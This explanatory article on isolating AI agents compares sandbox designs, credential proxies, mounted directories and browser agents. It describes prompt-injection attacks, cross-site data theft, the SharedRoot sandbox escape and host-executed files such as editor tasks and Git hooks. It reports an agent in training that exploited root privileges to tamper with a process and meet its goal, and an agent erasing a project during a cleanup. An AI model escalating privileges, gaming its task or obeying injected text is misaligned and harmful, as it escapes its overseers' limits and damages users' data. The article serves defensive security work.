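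Anthropic moved local tool servers out of the guest because updates to the virtual machine tended to break the software the servers depended on, and because companies found the servers harder to audit there. Some servers had to run on the host anyway, since they worked with a database or another program on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats local tool servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

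Both moves made Cowork more dependable and reduced the hypervisor's role. For instance, edits that Claude makes with its file tools now depend on the desktop application's permission checks.

The cloud version runs the loop and the code in the same temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, all new tasks on individual plans have run this way since October 6, 2026, with no option to keep them local. Anthropic directs people to Claude Code if they want tasks to run only on their own computer.

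In a cloud session, the install command writes to the sandbox's own disk. If the task needs a file from the user's computer, Claude requests it from the desktop application, which sends a copy of only that file. Claude can also write to folders that the user has connected, but only while the application is open. The task can continue after the user closes the laptop, but Anthropic's servers process any local file that Claude opens.

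Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends. The files that Claude delivered remain in the user's account, but Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* warns that other working files are lost. Memory, the notes that Claude keeps about a user between conversations, also survives, so what comes up in a cloud task can influence later chats.

### Docker Sandboxes: the whole agent in a microVM

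Docker puts the agent itself inside the microVM, so the boundary applies to its file tools as well as its shell commands. An install command runs on the guest's kernel, and its download goes through Docker's proxy on the host. If tests need a database in a container, the agent can start it with the guest's own Docker Engine. Claude Code's sandbox would need an exception for the command that starts the container.

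Developers can give the agent their project in two ways. The simpler one is a direct mount, which is the default when they start an agent from the project's folder. Docker's *Architecture* says that the guest works directly on the host's files, so changes appear on both sides at once without copying. The folder has the same path in the guest as on the host, so developers can find any file named in an error message.

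The other way is clone mode, in which the agent works on a private copy made with Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. The library and any edits stay in the guest. After the agent saves its work as commits (recorded sets of changes), the developer fetches them and decides which to merge into the project.

Docker recommends clone mode for unfamiliar agents and for running several agents on one project, since the agents can't interfere with each other's Git records. But a Git clone contains only committed work, so the developer first has to commit any half-finished changes that the agent should build on.

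A developer can also create a sandbox without a project, in which case the agent starts with only the guest's disk. In every mode, the guest's disk lasts until the developer deletes the sandbox, so the developer doesn't have to set everything up again each day.

### Letting an agent use a credential without seeing it

An agent has to authenticate itself before a service will respond to it. In Docker's design, the agent has a placeholder instead of the real key for its AI model. It sends a request containing the placeholder out of the guest. The proxy on the host checks that the destination is allowed, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. The response comes back through the proxy, and the real key never enters the guest.

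Claude Code's sandbox can do something similar, called masking, if the developer sets it up. Sandboxed commands get a placeholder that changes with each session. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request before replacing the placeholder, and the setting that allows this is still experimental.

Requests to Amazon's cloud are harder for the proxy to handle because each carries a signature calculated from the secret key and the contents of the request. A program that has only a placeholder will produce a wrong signature, so the proxy calculates a new one with the real key. Anthropic notes that some requests, such as streaming uploads, still fail.

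In Cowork's local sessions, the user's main credentials stay on the host, and the guest receives a token with fewer rights for that session only. Anthropic can cancel this token without affecting the user's own access. Claude Code's cloud sessions combine a limited token with a proxy outside the virtual machine, which holds the developer's GitHub token and gives the sandbox a more limited one.

The agent can still misuse a credential while it has access, as with SSH keys that stay on the host, but someone who copies everything in the sandbox gets only a placeholder or a token that soon expires. Claude Code can also limit each masked credential to particular destinations, so the proxy never sends the GitHub token anywhere else.

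### The designs compared

The table lists the defaults where a design has several settings. It does not cover an agent sending data to an approved network destination, which is possible in any of these designs when network access is on.

| Design | What enforces the boundary | What the agent can change outside | Where credentials are | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer | Those on the user's computer are out of reach | Files the user downloaded |
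| Claude Code's sandbox | The host's kernel | The working directory and a temporary directory | On the same computer, readable unless hidden or masked | All changes to those directories |
| Cowork, local session | The hypervisor for code; the desktop application for file tools | Folders the user connected | The host's keychain, with a session token in the guest | Changes to those folders |
| Cowork, cloud session | A temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, with a proxy outside it | Folders the user connected, while the desktop application is open | Connector tokens are outside; the sandbox has short-lived session tokens | Delivered files, changes to connected folders, and memory |
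| Docker, direct mount | The hypervisor and a proxy on the host | The project's folder | On the host, where the proxy adds them to requests | Project changes, plus the guest's disk until deletion |
| Docker, clone mode | The hypervisor and a proxy on the host | Nothing in the project until the developer fetches commits | As above, but any secrets in the project's folder are readable | Fetched commits, plus the guest's disk until deletion |

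### Why sandboxes share anything

A writable project folder is the most common shared item because it is the easiest way to get the agent's work out of the sandbox. The developer can watch files change, open them in an editor and run the program straight away. In clone mode or claude.ai, someone has to transfer the results first. That is a natural time to review them, and with a direct mount the review is easy to skip. Docker advises developers who use direct mounts to treat changed files like "a pull request from an untrusted contributor", meaning a stranger's proposed edits.

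Sandboxes allow network access mostly so that agents can install software. An operator could put every package in the sandbox's disk image beforehand, as Anthropic does for customers who switch the network off. But nobody can predict every library a project will need, and each update would require a new image. Allowing access to a few package registries is far less work, and Anthropic suggests doing so as a second step, once a company is comfortable running the sandbox with no network.

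Some sharing is for speed. Docker caches recently read project files on the host's side of a direct mount, because commands that scan a whole project would otherwise cross the boundary thousands of times. It doesn't share downloaded packages or container images between sandboxes, so ten sandboxes that need the same large image each download and store their own copy. This is tolerable for one developer, but an organization running hundreds of agents has a strong reason to download each package once and serve it to all of them from a package cache. OpenAI's research environment had a shared package server of this kind.

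Other items save people from repeating work. With Cowork's memory, users don't have to explain their preferences in every session, and Docker's shared skills store lets a developer install a set of instructions once for several agents. Local tool servers let an agent query a database already running on the developer's computer without copying the data into the guest.

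## How are browsing agents contained?

A coding agent mostly works on files, and a sandbox can keep the important ones out of the agent's virtual machine, but a browsing agent mostly works with accounts on other people's servers. If a user asks an agent to find a hotel receipt in their email and enter the amount in their employer's online expenses form, the agent needs access to both accounts but may not need any files from the user's computer.

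When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. Until the session ends, the site treats any request with that cookie as coming from the user, and it usually can't distinguish an agent's clicks from a person's. So an agent in a perfectly isolated virtual machine can still send mail, buy things or delete photographs if its browser is signed in, and deleting the machine afterwards won't undo those actions.

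### What a browser already isolates

Browsers have long had their own protections. Chrome runs web pages in processes with few rights on the computer, so a malicious page can't simply open the user's files, and it keeps different sites in separate processes. Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin (roughly, one web address) from reading or changing another origin's pages and cookies, so a malicious site in one tab can't read the bank balance shown in another.

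These rules restrict web pages but not the user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into another. An agent that operates the browser can do the same. If a prompt injection on a malicious page succeeds, the agent may carry data between sites that the browser would otherwise keep apart.

In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with AI agents (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). In several, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They demonstrated cross-site data theft in ChatGPT Atlas, then OpenAI's browser. Chrome with Gemini, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Chrome extension met the preconditions for the same attack, but the researchers did not demonstrate it on them. The attack also required the sensitive site to let other sites embed its pages, which limits how many sites it would work on.

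The older protections still matter, because a flaw in the browser could let a page do damage without tricking the agent. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that many browsers with agents are weeks or months behind on security fixes for Chromium, the open-source software they share with Chrome.

### A remote browser

One design runs the agent's browser on the provider's servers, typically in a virtual machine that the provider can discard after the task. OpenAI offered a remote browser in ChatGPT agent from July 2025 and has since replaced it with what it calls cloud browser. Based on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the expenses task would go roughly like this:

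1. The user describes the task, and ChatGPT opens a browser on a separate computer in the cloud. By default, it asks for permission before it visits a new site.
2. At the email service's sign-in page, ChatGPT pauses while another model checks for signs of phishing. The user then types the password into a form that sends it directly to the remote browser, so the model doesn't see it.
3. The remote browser stores the cookie from the email service. The agent finds the receipt, and the user signs in to the expenses site in the same way.
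4. The agent fills in the form. ChatGPT should ask the user to confirm any action that is hard to reverse or creates a commitment, such as a payment.
5. Both sign-ins remain available for later tasks until they expire or the user clears them.

The cloud browser can't use the cookies, history, open tabs or saved passwords in the user's own browser. If a malicious page broke out of the cloud browser's process sandbox, it would reach a computer in the cloud instead of the user's laptop. But that computer would also hold the cookies for every account the user had signed in to through the cloud browser.

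Notebookcheck covered the sign-in feature under the heading "The password is not the problem". The agent can misuse an open session without seeing the password, just as it can misuse SSH keys that stay on the host.

A cloud browser is less disposable if its cookies survive between tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI still told people to use its cloud browser only for tasks on public websites that required no sign-in or payment. An agent used this way had no signed-in website to misuse if it followed a hidden instruction. OpenAI then added sign-ins that persist between tasks, as they had in ChatGPT agent. This is more convenient, and many errands people want to delegate involve an account, but a new task now starts with access left over from earlier ones.

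### The user's own browser

In the other design, the agent uses the browser the user already has. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an add-on that connects Chrome to Codex, the company's coding agent, for tasks that need the user's existing sign-ins. The user installs it, accepts Chrome's permission prompts and describes the task. The agent then opens tabs in the user's own profile, which is where Chrome keeps one person's cookies, history, bookmarks and settings. If the profile already has the necessary cookies, nobody has to sign in for the expenses task.

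Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change data on all websites, read and change browsing history from all signed-in devices, manage downloads and communicate with other programs on the computer. OpenAI's software then asks the user by default before using a new website, and always before using the history. These limits depend on OpenAI's software, because Chrome has already granted the extension all the permissions it requested.

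Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, so anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* suggests using a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts such as banking or healthcare. This takes little effort and provides much of the benefit of a remote browser, but if a page's code escaped the process sandbox, it would still be running on the user's computer.

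The browser built into OpenAI's desktop app is a similar compromise. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, it runs on the user's computer but keeps its own cookies, and OpenAI directs users to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing sessions.

### Sessions, downloads, clipboards and profiles

A browser has several shared writable resources, which are things the agent can change and that people or systems outside the sandbox later rely on. Who shares them depends on the design.

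| Resource | Remote browser | User's own browser |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in session | Accounts the user signed in to there | Every account already open in the profile |
| Downloads folder | On the remote machine until someone transfers the files | On the user's disk, where other programs can open the files |
| Clipboard | The remote machine's | The one the user pastes from |
| Saved profile | Later tasks inherit its cookies | The user and other extensions rely on it every day |

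An agent can write to the browser session by changing which account the browser is using. Trail of Bits got an agent to log a user in to an attacker's account without any visible sign. A user who didn't notice might then type private information into that account. In other tests, agents could add pages to the user's browsing history that the user had never chosen to visit.

Soon after Atlas launched, Fortune (2025) reported a demonstration in which a web page used hidden copy actions to change the clipboard, so that the user might later paste something they had never copied. Atlas's agent could not download files, install extensions or open other files on the computer. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working in August 2026, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads among the improvements in the successor. Downloads make the agent more useful but also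 let it put files on the user's disk.

Extensions in a browser profile can also manipulate the agent. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes research in which malicious extensions manipulated agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. A separate profile helps against this only if the user doesn't install the same extensions in it.

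### How often does prompt injection succeed?

Most published measurements come from the developers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the share of attacks that the model resisted, which the table below converts to the share that succeeded. Willison (2025) describes Anthropic's first test of its Chrome extension, and Anthropic published a harder one in November 2025. VentureBeat and The Decoder reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

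| Date | Agent | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, model only | Visual browser: following irrelevant instructions | 5% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, model only | Visual browser: leaking data already in the conversation | 22% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, model only | Visual browser: fetching data and then leaking it | 33% |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, no mitigations | 123 test cases, agent working autonomously | 23.6% |
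| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 in Chrome | Adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment; share of all attacks | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with new safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
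| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 in Chrome | Internal test combining known effective techniques | Under 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Some count individual attacks, while the Opus 4.6 rows show the chance that at least one of many attempts works, which is closer to what an attacker who can keep trying would face. It isn't safe to convert one kind of figure into the other. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual figure was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

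Attack success rates in Anthropic's browser tests have still fallen a lot, and the newest results are very good. But if attacks had a true success rate of 1%, a test of 129 random scenarios would show no successes more than a quarter of the time, and real attackers will look for scenarios the testers didn't think of. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts.

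Tests can also miss the failure that matters most for isolation, which is an agent carrying data from one site to another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) points out that existing attacks mainly target individual pages, and introduces a benchmark for these cross-site transfers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) judged that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Even if the success rate of attacks keeps falling, what a successful attack can do will depend on which accounts the agent can use.

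### Working without accounts

The simplest way to limit a browsing agent is to keep it out of the user's accounts. OpenAI explained that in Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies and was not signed in to any account unless the user specifically approved it. Trail of Bits recommends a similar short-term fix for any browser agent, which is to use a separate browser that can't use or change the user's cookies, history or stored data.

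A logged-out agent can't do the expenses task. The user can sign in for that one task, but then the agent has access to the email account again. Even a logged-out agent can leak whatever the user has told it or return false information. Trail of Bits got one to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, an attack that required no account.

### Limits on which sites an agent may combine

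In the longer term, Trail of Bits would like browsers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation. The agent could make requests freely while the list was empty, and could contact only the listed origin if there was one. It could make no requests if there were two or more, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

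This rule is easy to check, but it would stop the expenses task as soon as the agent had read both sites. Google's design for Chrome is more permissive. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that an unrestricted agent could in effect bypass the separation between sites, and proposes giving each task a list of read-only sites and a list of read-writable sites, where the agent may also click and type. For the expenses task, the email service could be read-only and the expenses site read-writable. A hidden instruction in an email could still corrupt the claim, but the agent couldn't send mail or post the receipt on a third site.

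In Chrome, a gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task. It doesn't see the content of web pages, so an attacker can't influence it directly. Chrome also blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public address, since the address itself could contain private data.

The first version tracked only the read-writable list. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, weeks after Google's announcement, that Chrome with Gemini still met the preconditions for their attack. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes limiting the agent to relevant sites but doesn't mention separate lists for reading and writing.

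Site limits can't help when the attack and the target are on the same site. In OpenAI's test of Atlas, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. A site limit that allowed the agent to send the reply would also have allowed it to send the letter. For such cases, Chrome uses a separate model to compare each proposed action with the user's goal. This model receives only a description of the action, so it isn't exposed to the attacker's text but has less information to judge by.

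### Confirmation before consequential actions

A confirmation request might have stopped the resignation letter. Chrome's agent must get the user's approval before it visits certain banking and medical sites or signs in with a saved password. Chrome checks the sites against a fixed list, so the model doesn't decide which ones need approval. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause".

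ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure that OpenAI considers an underestimate. For financial transactions and high-stakes messages, the rate was at least 99.9%. The lower overall rate comes from actions that don't look important. For example, typing a summary into a form can leak the contents of a mailbox, but the agent and the user may both see no need for confirmation.

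People also approve agents' requests too readily, as Anthropic's experiment with coding agents showed. ChatGPT agent had a watch mode for sensitive sites that paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This kept the user present but removed much of the reason to delegate the task. One of OpenAI's selling points for the cloud browser is that it can keep working after the user closes the computer, and Claude in Chrome's main side panel now approves lower-risk actions automatically by default.

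Consent screens are another weakness. Many websites show one before they give another application access to an account, on the assumption that the account's owner will be clicking. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that injected page text could make browser agents approve access that the user's task had never mentioned. Such access can continue after the browser is gone. The paper proposes that the server compare the requested access with what the task authorized, which would not require changing the model.

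### A browser that ran as root

The danger discussed so far is that an agent would misuse a website's ordinary functions. In a technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI describes a training exercise in which the agent bypassed the website instead. The task was to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make its "updated" time match a specified value, but the site's interface had no way to set the time.

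The agent explored its environment and found that its browser ran with root privileges. It used them to gain wider root access, then changed the time by interfering with a running process. The training system rewarded the result, which makes a model more likely to try similar things again. OpenAI later found that such out-of-bounds probing had become more common over part of the model's training.

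The boundary between the browser and the rest of its environment failed. The site could enforce its rules only on people who used its interface, and the browser's privileges let the agent bypass that interface. No attacker was involved, and neither a logged-out mode nor a confirmation before purchases would have helped.

The agent could reach the process that controlled the time. On a public social network, root access on the browser's machine would not have let the agent change the time, because the post would have been stored on someone else's server. Running the browser under an ordinary account would have made the change harder, and putting the website on a separate machine would have protected it even if the agent had gained root access on the browser's machine.

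## How can a mounted directory expose the host?

The browser in OpenAI's training exercise interfered with a process on its own machine. With a mounted directory, an agent can change files on the host without attacking anything, because the host makes the changes for it. The danger depends on which directories the host lets the guest access, and on whether the host or the guest enforces that limit.

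### How a host directory appears inside a guest

On Macs, Claude Cowork's local sessions use VirtioFS, which lets a guest treat a directory on the host as part of its own file tree. Suppose a user has connected a folder of receipts, and a program in the guest saves a total there. The write happens roughly like this:

1. The program asks the guest's kernel to write to the file. The guest's kernel checks whether the program's guest account has permission.
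2. The guest's kernel recognizes that the file is on a mount. Instead of writing to the guest's virtual disk, it places a request in memory that the host can read.
3. A process on the host picks up the request and opens the real file. It can refuse if, for example, the host shares the directory as read-only.
4. The host's kernel checks whether that process has permission. The process runs under the user's own account, so it can normally write to anything the user can.

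The host's kernel receives no information about which guest account made the request, so files that only the Mac's administrator can change stay protected even if the request came from guest root. This protection is limited, since a person's private keys, photographs and work documents nearly all belong to their ordinary account.

The hypervisor is working as designed when it passes on such a write. It is meant to keep the guest away from memory and devices that belong to others, and the shared directory is a device that somebody deliberately gave to the guest. If the host shares more than the user realizes, an agent can therefore damage the host through the mount even when the hypervisor has no flaws.

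### The SharedRoot escape

On July 23, 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI published an escape from Cowork's virtual machine that they called SharedRoot. Oren Yomtov, the principal security researcher who led the work, described connecting one folder to a new session and sending one short message. According to The Next Web, the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac, far outside that folder, without a permission prompt.

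Cowork had shared the Mac's whole file system with the guest, as a writable mount at a location that only guest root was supposed to open. The agent's commands ran under an ordinary guest account, which could use only the connected folder. Only the guest's permission check kept the agent away from the user's other files, because the process on the host would have opened any of them on request.

A publicly known security flaw in Linux, CVE-2026-46331, then removed the guest's check. Linux often keeps a single copy of a file in memory for several programs, and it should make a private copy before one of them changes its own version. A mistake in the code that manages network traffic could put some changes in the shared copy instead. *SharedRoot* (2026), an analysis by the security company SOCRadar, explains that a privileged Cowork service in the guest also used some of the same files as the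 session. The flaw and these shared files together let the agent become guest root.

The Linux kernel's maintainers scored the flaw at 7.8 out of 10, while Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute Linux, scored it at 6.7. SOCRadar attributes the difference to assumptions about what an attacker needs beforehand. None of these scores could account for one product's setup, in which root access in the guest was enough to reach a Mac's entire file system.

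SOCRadar considers the broad mount the most consequential part of the design, which seems right. Updating the guest's kernel would close this route, but another flaw that gave root access in the guest would expose the same mount. If the guest had received only the connected folder, root access there would have added very little access to the host, because the agent could already use that folder.

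Accomplish AI estimates that an attacker could have reached the files of about 500,000 people. Techzine specifies that these were Mac users who ran Cowork locally before Anthropic's update. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of SharedRoot by attackers. Accomplish AI's researchers tested it on their own Mac and did not establish whether it also worked on Windows.

An attack of this kind leaves some traces because the writes happen on the host. SOCRadar suggests looking for unexpected file changes outside the connected folders during or shortly after a session. A record of such a change would probably show that a Cowork process changed the file, but not which command in the guest caused it.

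### What Anthropic had described

Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that Cowork mounted the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". This is hard to reconcile with a mount of the whole file system. Anthropic may have been describing what the agent's ordinary account could see, which would have been accurate as long as the guest's permissions held. Or it may have been describing the first version of Cowork, and the mount may have changed since.

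Neither explanation does much to reconcile the researchers' finding with the purpose of the design. Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude could still damage the workspace, but that the architecture was meant to keep it from reaching anything else until the user added connectors. According to the researchers, however, guest root could override the limit on which of the Mac's files the agent could reach.

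Convenience may be the reason for sharing a whole disk, since users connect folders during a session and attaching a new directory to a running virtual machine can be awkward. For example, Anthropic's instructions for companies that run Claude Desktop through other providers say that if a user of Cowork on Windows maps a network drive after the sandbox has started, shell commands can't reach it until the sandbox restarts. The file tools still work because they run on the host. Sharing everything at the start and letting the guest choose the visible folders would avoid such restarts, but Anthropic has not given this as its reason.

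### Whether Anthropic fixed it

Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative", without a direct fix, according to The Next Web, citing The Hacker News. It treated their suggested changes as defense in depth, meaning extra protection around a boundary it already considers adequate. In Anthropic's favor, the flaw that gave root access in the guest was in Linux, and the attack needed several conditions to hold at once. But Cowork is designed to run code in the guest, so an attacker who could influence the agent already had a place to start.

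Reports disagree about whether Anthropic fixed the issue. 9to5Mac describes the affected users as those running Cowork "prior to it being patched". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), also says Anthropic addressed the issue. The Next Web reports no direct fix and says that people who still ran Cowork locally remained exposed unless they hardened their own settings.

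Much of the confusion comes from Cowork's move to the cloud, which took most new tasks out of the local virtual machine. A cloud session has no mount of the Mac's disk, so SharedRoot has nothing to open there. Anthropic's own pages give the order of events:

- In June 2026, the Anthropic guide to Cowork's architecture described only sessions that ran on the user's device.
- On July 7, Anthropic announced Cowork for web and mobile, with sessions running remotely in beta. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that the cloud would be the default, and that local sessions would still work.
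- On July 23, sixteen days later, Accomplish AI published SharedRoot.
- By October, according to the current version of the Anthropic guide, Pro and Max subscribers could run a task locally only if they had started it on that device before October 6.

Anthropic therefore announced the move before the public learned of the flaw, and presented it as a way to keep tasks running after the computer shuts down. The researchers must have reported the flaw privately earlier, so these dates don't rule it out as another reason for the move. The move reduced the number of people exposed but didn't fix the local design.

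None of these pages mentions SharedRoot or a narrower mount on Macs. Anthropic may have updated the guest's kernel in an ordinary release, which would have stopped the published attack without changing the mount.

The local design is also still in use. In November 2026, Anthropic told government customers that their edition of Cowork always runs shell commands in a local virtual machine. The company says these commands can work on the attached folders, a scratch area and some read-only reference material, but not the rest of the user's files. It doesn't specify whether the host or the guest enforces this limit. A security reviewer would need to ask, because the May description included a similar promise.

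### When the guest trusts a file on the host

Sharing can also expose the guest to changes made on the host. A virtual machine's disk is usually an ordinary file on the host, called a disk image, which contains the guest's operating system and programs. In CVE-2026-7574, software used the disk image without an integrity check, so anyone who could change the file on the host could choose what ran in the guest. An integrity check would compare the image with a known fingerprint or signature before the machine started, and block the start if they didn't match.

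People disagree about how serious such flaws are. The security company Armadin found a way to run commands as root in Cowork's virtual machine on Windows, along with another flaw that removed its network restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) says that Armadin reported the flaws on March 20, and that Anthropic replied four days later that they did not qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host.

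That position is reasonable if the virtual machine is meant to protect the host from the agent. A program running under the user's account can already read the user's documents, so taking over the guest adds little. It might still give an attacker the guest's session token and a convenient place to hide, since the host's security software can't see what runs inside the guest. But this argument applies only to attacks that begin on the host. SharedRoot began in the guest and ended on the host, which is the kind of attack the virtual machine was meant to block.

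### Damage inside the right folder

An agent can destroy someone's work without escaping the virtual machine. In a report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent misapplied an ordinary request to clean up its own files and erased a whole project's code. Even a perfect hypervisor and a mount limited to the project's folder would have allowed every deletion.

Mounts make this kind of accident harder to undo, because replacing the guest doesn't restore files on the host. Shell commands also normally delete files without moving them to the Trash, so recovery depends on a backup or version history that the agent couldn't delete.

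An approval prompt helps only if it covers every way of deleting a file. Anthropic's product page *Claude Cowork* states that "Deleting anything needs your approval." The desktop application can ask before its own file tools delete something. Shell commands are more difficult, because a script that tidies a folder may delete files partway through, and the application would have to detect that from the script's text. In the government edition, Cowork runs shell commands without a prompt by default because they run in the virtual machine. A mount that blocks deletions could fill this gap, since it would block them from any program.

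### Narrow mounts and what each mode allows

The simplest protection is to mount less. Anthropic lets administrators list the folders that users may attach. It advises them to choose working folders, such as one inside Documents, and warns against listing the home folder. An agent that needs only one document doesn't need a whole folder. In the government edition, Cowork copies individually attached files into a separate directory, or gives them a second name there that points to the same stored data, and mounts that directory as read-only. The agent can't change the files, but if Cowork used a second name, it may see edits that the user makes during the conversation.

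The mount's mode limits what the agent can do with the files it sees. All rows of the table except the last apply when the host enforces this mode.

| What the host shares | What the agent can't do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One folder, read-only | Change or delete the originals | Read any secrets in the folder, and leak them if it has a way to send them |
| One folder, writable without deletion | Remove files | Overwrite their contents and add new files |
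| One folder, fully writable | Reach the user's other files | Change or delete everything in the folder |
| The whole disk, with the guest hiding most of it | Reach hidden files while its guest account stays ordinary | As guest root, change anything the user can |

A read-only mount suits material that an agent should consult but has no reason to edit, such as last year's accounts. It is a poor way to share a home folder because, as Anthropic points out, Claude can read every folder on an administrator's list, whatever the mode. Read-only mode also prevents changes only if it applies to every tool that can reach the folder. Marking a home folder as read-only stops Claude from changing it in Cowork, but not in the desktop application's coding sessions, which run outside the virtual machine.

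The mode that forbids deletion is hard to get right because many programs save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, which removes the previous version. If the mount blocks this kind of renaming, those programs can't save, but if it allows it, the agent can replace a document with an empty file of the same name. Blocking deletion is still worthwhile because it protects against careless cleanups, which are a common accident, but only a separate copy protects the contents.

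Docker's clone mode provides such a copy for projects in Git. However, office workers rarely keep their documents in Git, and comparing two versions of forty spreadsheets would be tedious. A writable folder with a recent backup is probably more realistic for them.

### Why symbolic links need care

A list of permitted folders works only if the software enforcing it checks where each path actually leads. A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file or directory, and most programs follow it automatically. A link inside a permitted folder can therefore lead to a directory outside it.

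With a narrow mount, such a link is normally harmless to the host as long as only the guest follows it. The guest's kernel looks up the link's destination in the guest's file tree, where the user's private files don't exist. But a program on the host that opens the link looks up the destination in the host's file tree and finds the real files. Cowork's file tools run on the host in local sessions, so they have to guard against this.

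Suppose an agent may use only a folder called Receipts, which contains a symbolic link named "old" that points to a directory elsewhere on the Mac. A program that only compares text would approve a path beginning with "Receipts/old" because it starts with the right folder. The operating system would then follow the link and open a file outside Receipts. Anthropic's engineers therefore warn that software must resolve symbolic links before checking the path. According to the company's instructions for administrators, Claude Desktop applies its list of allowed folders this way, which also handles paths that use ".." to leave a folder.

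Claude Code had a flaw of this kind, although it doesn't use a virtual machine by default. According to the security advisory *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, reproduced in the vulnerability database Vulners, its sandbox let commands create links that pointed outside the workspace. The sandbox limited where those commands could write, but Claude Code also had a process outside the sandbox. When that process later wrote to a path containing such a link, it followed the link and changed a file outside the workspace. This was another confused deputy, since the process used its own permissions to write to a destination the sandboxed command had chosen.

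Even if software resolves the link before checking it, another program can change the link after the check and just before the file opens. Software can avoid this by checking the path and opening the file in a single operation. Since 2020, Linux has let a program ask the kernel to open a path only if every step of it stays inside a given directory.

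## How can a file written inside the sandbox run outside it?

Ordinary project files, like symbolic links, can be dangerous when a program on the host uses them. The agent writes a file in a folder it is allowed to change, and a program on the host later runs the file or applies the settings in it. The agent breaks no sandbox rule, because the host program takes the action that the sandbox would have blocked. That program has the developer's permissions and may run days after the agent has finished.

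### A task that runs when a project opens

Many code editors let a project define tasks, which are commands the editor can run for the developer, such as one that starts a test server. In Microsoft's VS Code, a task can start as soon as someone opens the project's folder.

Suppose an agent works in a virtual machine with a writable mount of a project on the host, and the developer asks it to make the project easier for newcomers. The agent adds an editor task that prints "Remember to run the tests" whenever the project opens. Because of the mount, the task settings appear on the host at once. The developer then deletes the virtual machine. The next morning, the developer opens the project on the host, the editor reads the settings, and a terminal on the host prints the reminder.

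This does no harm, but a command the agent wrote has run on the host. The editor started it, so neither the hypervisor nor any rule in the guest applied to it. Another command in the same place could have read the developer's private keys.

Google's Antigravity, an editor built on VS Code for working with agents, inherited this feature. Its agent could not write to several sensitive files in the project, including some in the editor's settings folder. Lisichkin (2026) found in *A time bomb in .vscode* that the task settings were missing from the list of protected files. The project's own settings could also stop the editor from asking before it ran a task.

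Editors are only one kind of program that acts on project files. Docker lists several others in its warning about direct mounts, which applies even though its agents run in microVMs:

| Files the agent can change | What acts on them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks | Git on the host | When the developer commits, pushes or does certain other things in Git |
| Build files | The build tool or package manager | During a build or installation |
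| Editor settings | The editor | When the developer opens the project |
| Settings for AI agents | An agent that the developer starts on the host | Automatically, at set moments |
| Settings for automated testing | The service that tests the project's code | When the developer pushes changes to it |

Programmers have relied on files like these for years to save a lot of repeated work. They could reasonably let editors and build tools act on the files when colleagues wrote them and other colleagues read them. An agent can now change a dozen of them in a minute, possibly following a stranger's instructions on a web page it has just read.

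### What an ordinary diff leaves out

Developers usually check an agent's work with a diff, Git's line-by-line list of what changed. Git hooks are scripts that Git runs at set moments, for example to check the code's formatting before each commit. Git stores them in the directory that holds its own records, where it doesn't track changes. Docker therefore warns that a changed hook won't appear in an ordinary diff and that developers have to inspect hooks separately.

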